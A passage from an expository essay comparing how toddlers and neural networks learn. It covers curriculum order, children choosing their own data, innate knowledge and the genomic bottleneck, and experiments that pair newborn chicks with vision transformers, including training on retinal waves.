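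The results allow a rough conversion from signal to data. With training held equal, going from 14,000 to 102,000 pictures of the house raised the standard method's accuracy by 4.9 points. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of pictures, a gain of one point is worth

$$\left(\frac{102{,}000}{14{,}000}\right)^{1/4.9} \approx 1.5$$

times as many pictures. Knowing where a view came from would then save a learner about a third of its pictures. It would help more with other tasks, since Zhu and colleagues found clearer advantages in recognising rooms and judging positions, especially in buildings the model had not trained on.

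### Does the order of experience matter?

For the first months, an infant's vision is blurry and she spends most of her time lying down or being held. Later she sees sharply, crawls and encounters more of her surroundings. The early limits may be something she has to overcome, or this may be a good order in which to learn.

In *Potential Downside of High Initial Visual Acuity* (2018), Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues found that networks trained on blurred pictures of faces and then on sharp ones recognised faces over a wider range of blur than networks trained on sharp pictures from the start. Blur hides fine detail, so a network has to use the layout of the whole face. The benefit does not seem to extend to everything a child has to recognise. Hojin Jang and Frank Tong found in 2021 that networks trained in the same order on other objects lost much of their ability to recognise blurred ones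 once training moved on to sharp pictures.

In *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos* (2023), Saber Sheybani and colleagues divided head-camera video by the infants' age and trained self-supervised models on the age groups in different orders. Models that began with the youngest infants' video did best on later tests. The researchers traced the benefit to the youngest infants' slow, simple views, which contain few objects and little movement. If they are right, the order would help any learner, because slow video makes it easy to tell which parts of successive frames belong together.

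Other results give less support to the idea that the order of children's experiences helps them learn. Training the Zero-shot World Model on one child's video in order of age made little difference, but the video began at nine months, after the period that mattered most in Sheybani and colleagues' study. In BabyLM, ordering text from simple to complex did not consistently help.

Order may also affect learners of different ages differently. In one experiment that Roembke and colleagues review, four-year-olds learned invented words better when the first pairings they encountered were correct, while young adults did best when the first pairings were wrong. The benefit extended to words whose pairings had been the same for everyone, so it probably came from how people paid attention.

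Children change as learners as they grow, and so does the data they receive. Frank and colleagues compared their models' progress on 40 common words with parents' reports of which words children know. They estimate that a one-year-old has been awake for 4,000 hours, more than the 2,441 hours in the models' training set, and still knows few of these words. During the second year, children's vocabulary grows much more steeply than the models' scores do. The models begin learning after very little data and improve gradually, partly because they start with an image encoder that is already trained and use the same learning method throughout.

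The comparison is approximate, since the models passed through their data 20 times in random order and parents may miss early comprehension. Per hour of experience, children learn words slowly in their first year and quickly in their second. Frank and colleagues suggest possible reasons for the change, including better memory and attention, richer visual and conceptual knowledge, and growing social skill. A signal such as pointing may be useless to a six-month-old and very useful a year later, so a model that receives every signal from the start of training might not benefit as a toddler does.

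### Children as curators of their own data

The people who build web datasets choose which pictures a model trains on, but a toddler partly chooses what she sees. She turns towards what interests her, brings it close until it fills her view, and holds it up or points at it until somebody names it. Oppenheimer reports that Yu calls this "embodied inference", meaning that children use their bodies, attention and social interactions to simplify the learning problem.

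This complicates Rowland and colleagues' claim that how children learn matters more than how much data they receive. If a child's actions produce better examples, then how she learns also determines what data she gets, and a count of hours or words can't separate the two. Their framework includes active exploration, so it can accommodate this, but the overlap makes their claim harder to test by comparing children with models trained on a fixed dataset.

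The gains measured in models so far are too small to explain the gap. If every signal were worth 1.5 times as much data, as position was in the virtual house, and the benefits multiplied, it would take about eleven signals to offset even the lowest estimate of CLIP's advantage in image-text pairs, 74 to 1. Some signals may be worth much more. Selecting the informative utterances removed over a third of a good model's errors. But most of the other gains come from one laboratory's toys, one virtual house or one set of recordings, and independent groups have not yet replicated many of them. Researchers have also tended to test one signal at a time, while a toddler who holds a cup, looks at it and hears its name receives several at once. The combination could be worth more than the separate gains suggest, or less if the signals mostly carry the same information.

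Head-camera recordings capture part of how a child selects what she sees. When a toddler picks up a cup and turns it, the camera records a large, changing view of the cup, and a model can learn from that view without having chosen it. The comparison between toddlers' and parents' views shows that models do benefit from the child's choices. The recordings contain much less information about where she was looking, what she felt and what she intended.

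A child's choices depend on what she already knows, so even a perfect recording of them would be a poorer match for what a model has learned. A child who doesn't know what a whisk is may hold one up, and her mother may then name it. That video is much less useful to a model that already identifies whisks but confuses ladles with spoons, and the model can't hold up a ladle to have it named. Shuffling the video weakens the match further, since a toddler's choices at 24 months depend on what she learned at 18 months.

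Researchers could measure this loss by letting one model move around a simulated home, choosing what to approach and which objects to have named, while a second model trains on a recording of everything the first one saw and heard. Because both models would get the same data, any difference in what they learn would come from choosing. The experiment would be more realistic with robots. Yu is leading a network of sites, including homes, dorms and cafes, where robots will operate alongside people. One aim is to find out whether what he has learned from toddlers can help the robots learn from their surroundings.

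## How much of the difference could be innate?

A baby may need less data than a model partly because her brain starts better prepared. Most networks trained on children's recordings begin with random weights, whereas evolution has shaped the wiring of a newborn's brain. Researchers disagree about how much knowledge that wiring contains.

### Core knowledge or general learning

Nativists such as the psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Susan Carey argue that infants have core knowledge from birth. *Are prime numbers special?* describes this as a set of dedicated mental systems, each for one basic category of knowledge. The usual examples are objects, agents and number. These systems seem to be evolutionarily old, since researchers find them across human cultures and in many other species. A child with such a system for objects would still have to learn what cups look like and what people call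 them, but not that a cup still exists when it is behind a teapot.

Joshua Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, emphasises built-in ways of thinking more than built-in facts. He argues that brains can "from the start" model the world, predict the effects of actions and choose actions that serve a goal, and that this is why they learn so much from so little. Mice, for example, have no language and brains a thousand times smaller than ours, yet they handle objects well. He represents this starting knowledge as probabilistic programs, which describe possible worlds and how likely each one is. Researchers have built only small prototypes of the full design, so nobody knows how much data it would save.

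*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) traces the dispute between nativists and empiricists to different views of a newborn's experience. Nativists consider this experience too sparse and noisy to learn from without rich innate structure. Empiricists think a general learning method is enough if the data is good, and they point to how orderly a newborn's experience is in space and time.

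Cusack and colleagues make a case for learning in their explanation of why human infants are helpless for so long. They propose that infants spend this time on self-supervised learning, which would produce something like a foundation model, a large network whose general training makes many later tasks easier to learn. Infants' senses already supply plenty of information, though infants can do little with it. A comparison of 271 events in brain development across 18 mammals also puts human birth relatively late in the sequence, which counts against the traditional explanation that infants are helpless because they are born early, with immature brains.

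This would fit the slow growth of children's vocabulary in the first year and its rapid growth in the second. Cusack and colleagues acknowledge that macaques pose a difficulty, because they are helpless for less time but seem to have similar visual representations. The proposal also leaves much of the data efficiency gap unexplained. Encoders trained on infants' video are far worse for learning words than encoders trained on web images, so an infant who builds a foundation model from such views must have a better way of learning from them. Cusack and colleagues list the innate biases behind infants' learning among the open questions.

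Experiments with infants rarely show whether knowledge is innate. Babies a few months old seem to know that hidden objects still exist, but *Origins of Knowledge* points out that this knowledge could be innate or learned early. The visual categories found in two-month-olds could also be innate or learned early.

### Four things that could be innate

| What is innate | Example in a child | Counterpart in a network |
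|---|---|---|
| Content | Expecting a hidden toy to still exist | Useful weights before training |
| Architecture | Brain cells that each respond to a small part of the view | Convolutional layers, which do the same |
| Learning rule | Linking views that closely follow one another | The loss |
| Attention | Looking at faces more than at other things | A rule for choosing training examples |

The clearest evidence for innate content comes from animals. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, describes deer mice that are raised by foster mothers of another species but still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. A child can't inherit the word "cup", because languages differ, but she might inherit expectations about objects that make the word easier to learn.

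Innate architecture often works together with learned content. When young rats first explore outside the nest, their brains immediately form a map of the space, but its contents depend on where they are. The Zero-shot World Model is a rough parallel, since its designers built in the structure and it learned the content from a child's video.

The best evidence for innate learning rules comes from newly hatched chicks. Pandey, Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which chicks that saw an object move too fast or jerkily later failed to recognise it properly. This suggests that their brains learn by linking views that follow one another smoothly.

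Experiments also support an innate interest in faces. Zador cites monkeys that preferred faces the first time they saw them. *Complex computation from developmental priors* lists recognizing face-like patterns in the womb among the abilities that seem to be built into human development. A newborn's preference for voices is harder to interpret, because a fetus can hear and might have learned it before birth. Either preference could require very little inherited information and still change what a child learns from.

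### Evolution as pretraining

If evolution has already trained the brain, comparing a toddler's few years of experience with a model's whole training set is misleading. Zador describes two nested loops. In the outer loop, evolution has selected among the brains of quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years. In the inner loop, each animal learns during its lifetime. Training a network from random weights has to accomplish what both loops do.

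But a child inherits only what fits in her genome. It has about three billion base pairs, each of which can be one of four kinds and so holds two bits:

$$3 \times 10^9 \times 2 = 6 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} \approx 750 \text{ megabytes}$$

Most of this has nothing to do with wiring the brain. By Zador's figures, a human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need

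$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the whole genome, even without recording the strength of each connection. By contrast, the tiny worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and its genome has ample room to list them all.

The genome is too small to specify every connection in the human brain, a limit Zador named the genomic bottleneck. Evolution therefore can't pass on individual connections the way ordinary pretraining passes on all or most of a network's weights. The genome has to supply rules for wiring a brain instead. These rules can be very short. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size.

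The genome is too small to encode a fully wired human brain, though it could encode some finished circuits. A language model with 7 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, about 19 times the genome's capacity. But even 1% of the genome could hold nearly 2 million weights of four bytes each.

### How much can a compact rule save?

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested how much ability can pass through such a bottleneck by using a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a larger one. Given labels for the two units in a connection, the small network produced that connection's weight. The researchers alternated between training the large network on a task and training the small one to reproduce the resulting weights.

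In one experiment, a genomic network with 1,973 parameters generated a network of about 636,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. The larger network scored 94% before its own training, compared with 10% for random weights and 98% after full training. On colour photographs in ten categories, a network generated by a genomic network 92 times smaller scored 76% before its own training, compared with 89% after full training. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) also found, on different tasks, that strict compression need not reduce performance.

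Compact rules can therefore save an individual learner a great deal of data. But on the photographs, the inherited weights gave the network a fixed head start and didn't make it learn faster afterwards. It started further along the same learning curve that a network with random weights followed. A two-year-old, by contrast, seems to need few examples for each new word.

The benefit for new tasks was mixed. When the researchers transferred only the first layer of a network trained on the photographs to a task with house numbers, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, while a direct copy of the layer needed 4.8. Transfer from handwritten digits to pictures of clothing made learning slightly slower than starting from random weights. General visual features seem to survive compression and help with new tasks, but knowledge specific to one task can slow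 learning.

In Shuvaev and colleagues' method, each generation also passed on what the trained network had learned. This gave the method an advantage over real evolution, because an animal's genes don't carry what it learned during its life.

### Raising chicks and networks in the same room

Researchers can control everything a chick sees, which they can't do with a baby. Chicks walk on the day they hatch and imprint on the first conspicuous object they see, so they try to stay near it. In an experiment by Justin Wood, 35 chicks hatched in darkness, and each then lived alone in a white chamber with two screens. For the first week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, Wood showed each chick its object on one screen and an unfamiliar object on the other. He showed the familiar object from 12 ranges of viewpoints,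 11 of them new. The chicks spent more time near their own object, even when the new view changed its appearance more than swapping the objects would have.

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine. They moved a virtual animal around it and recorded 80,000 pictures for each of the four versions of the experiment. They then trained vision transformers, which have no built-in assumption that neighbouring parts of a picture belong together. The loss for the picture at time *t* was

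$$\ell_t = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_t, z_{t+1})/\tau) + \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_t, z_{t+2})/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq t} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_t, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where $z_t$ is the picture's embedding, sim measures similarity and the sum covers the other pictures in the batch. This is like CLIP's loss, with the next two frames taking the place of the caption. The three frames span about 300 milliseconds.

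All the transformers recognised the object from new viewpoints at least as well as the chicks did, though the smallest did worse than the larger ones. Training on more pictures of the chamber improved their accuracy. Pandey, Wood and Wood concluded that transformers need no more data than newborn visual systems. Convolutional networks, which have more built-in visual structure, did 7.3% better.

The larger 2024 study measured how architecture and learning each contribute. Guessing would score 50%.

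| Convolutional network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, trained on successive frames | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers, trained on altered copies of single pictures | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers, trained on altered copies of single pictures | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The untrained 34-layer network did well, so architecture alone can provide much of an ability that looks learned. But the 10-layer network overtook it after training. Strong performance by a newborn animal is therefore weak evidence for innate knowledge of objects. Wood originally concluded that newborn brains contain powerful machinery for recognising objects, but the team now argues that they need only a general ability to learn from successive views.

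The experiments matched the surroundings of the chicks and transformers more closely than the amount of data they received. If a chick's brain takes in ten pictures a second and the chick sleeps half the time, it receives about 3 million in its first week. The transformers had only 80,000 different pictures but went through them 100 times, so they received more than the chick only if repeats are counted, which brings their total to 8 million.

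The networks and chicks were also tested differently. The researchers usually scored a network by training a classifier on labelled pictures of both objects from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges, whereas a chick got no labels and had seen only one object from one range. Transformers still matched the chicks when the classifier was trained on a single range, and most models could tell the objects apart in a test without labels. But networks trained on video from adults' head cameras did about as well as those trained in the virtual chamber, so the test seems to measure general visual features more than what a network learned about the chick's object.

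### Objects that jump between hiding places

Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, found stronger evidence for a built-in expectation that hidden objects still exist. They raised eight chicks in a virtual world where nothing ever disappeared behind anything else. When the object the chicks had been raised with later moved behind one of two screens, all eight spent more time near that screen than the other in the first minute.

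The team then raised four chicks in a world where, whenever the object went behind one screen, it came out from behind the other. After four days and thousands of such events, the chicks still searched behind the screen where the object had disappeared, as did four chicks raised with normal events. A learner that only adapted to its experience should have gone to the other screen.

The result comes from only eight chicks, and the reason for their behaviour is uncertain. Wood and colleagues interpret it as an inductive bias, meaning that something in the chicks' design favours some conclusions over others. The forum post *Woods' new preprint on object permanence* suggests that innate behaviour could be responsible instead, for instance if a chick goes to where it last saw its companion without having any expectations about hidden objects. Experience also matters, since chicks raised with objects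 that visibly jump from place to place do worse at finding hidden ones.

Training a network in the same rule-breaking world would be a useful next step. If it learned to search behind the other screen, the chicks would have a bias that the network lacks. The bias would make the chicks learn less from their data there, but in a normal world it would spare them from learning a rule that is always true.

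### From chicks to infants

Chicks have to find food and follow their mother within days, while human infants depend on their carers for years. Evolution may therefore have given chicks more innate abilities than infants. Bird and mammal brains share similar circuits but organise them differently. Imprinting is also specialised for learning about one important object, whereas a toddler has to learn that many different objects are all cups.

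The chick experiments show that a general learner can acquire one visual skill from very limited surroundings, and that at least one animal has an expectation that contrary experience doesn't easily change. Both could be true of infants, but researchers can't raise babies in such controlled surroundings to find out. The experiments also provide no direct evidence about word learning.

### Training before the eyes open

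A newborn's visual system may also have had some training already. Before an animal can see, bursts of activity called retinal waves spread across its retina. Mice open their eyes some days after birth, and shortly before then the waves begin to flow consistently in one direction. According to Williams, in *Retinal Activity Prepares Blind Newborn Mice for Vision*, this consistent flow helps set up the circuits that later detect motion.

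*Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2026) simulated up to 160,000 frames of a chick's retinal waves and trained transformers on them with the same kind of loss as in the chick study. The networks developed three features of newborn visual systems. Early layers became sensitive to the direction of edges, later layers grouped objects by shape more than by colour, and each successive layer responded to a larger area of the picture. Networks trained on the same frames in scrambled order developed none of these features. *Generic fitting models learn edge representations from prenatal retinal waves* (Pandey, Wood and colleagues, 2026) found that sensitivity to edges also emerged with waves from other species.

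Genes help build the retina that produces the waves and the brain that learns from them, so the transformer study goes too far in concluding that genes need not play a central role in organising the visual system. Retinal waves could be an efficient way around the genomic bottleneck, because the genome could store instructions for generating training data rather than store a trained network. They could also explain how chicks come to expect objects to persist without having seen any, since the waves are connected shapes that move continuously.

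Pandey, Wood and Wood speculate that a similar stage before ordinary training could narrow the learning gap between people and machines. They didn't test whether their networks then needed fewer pictures of the real world. Researchers could train one encoder on retinal waves and then on BabyView, and another on BabyView alone, and compare how much BabyView video each needs to reach the same accuracy. Retinal waves contain no words, so they could only reduce the data needed to learn to see.
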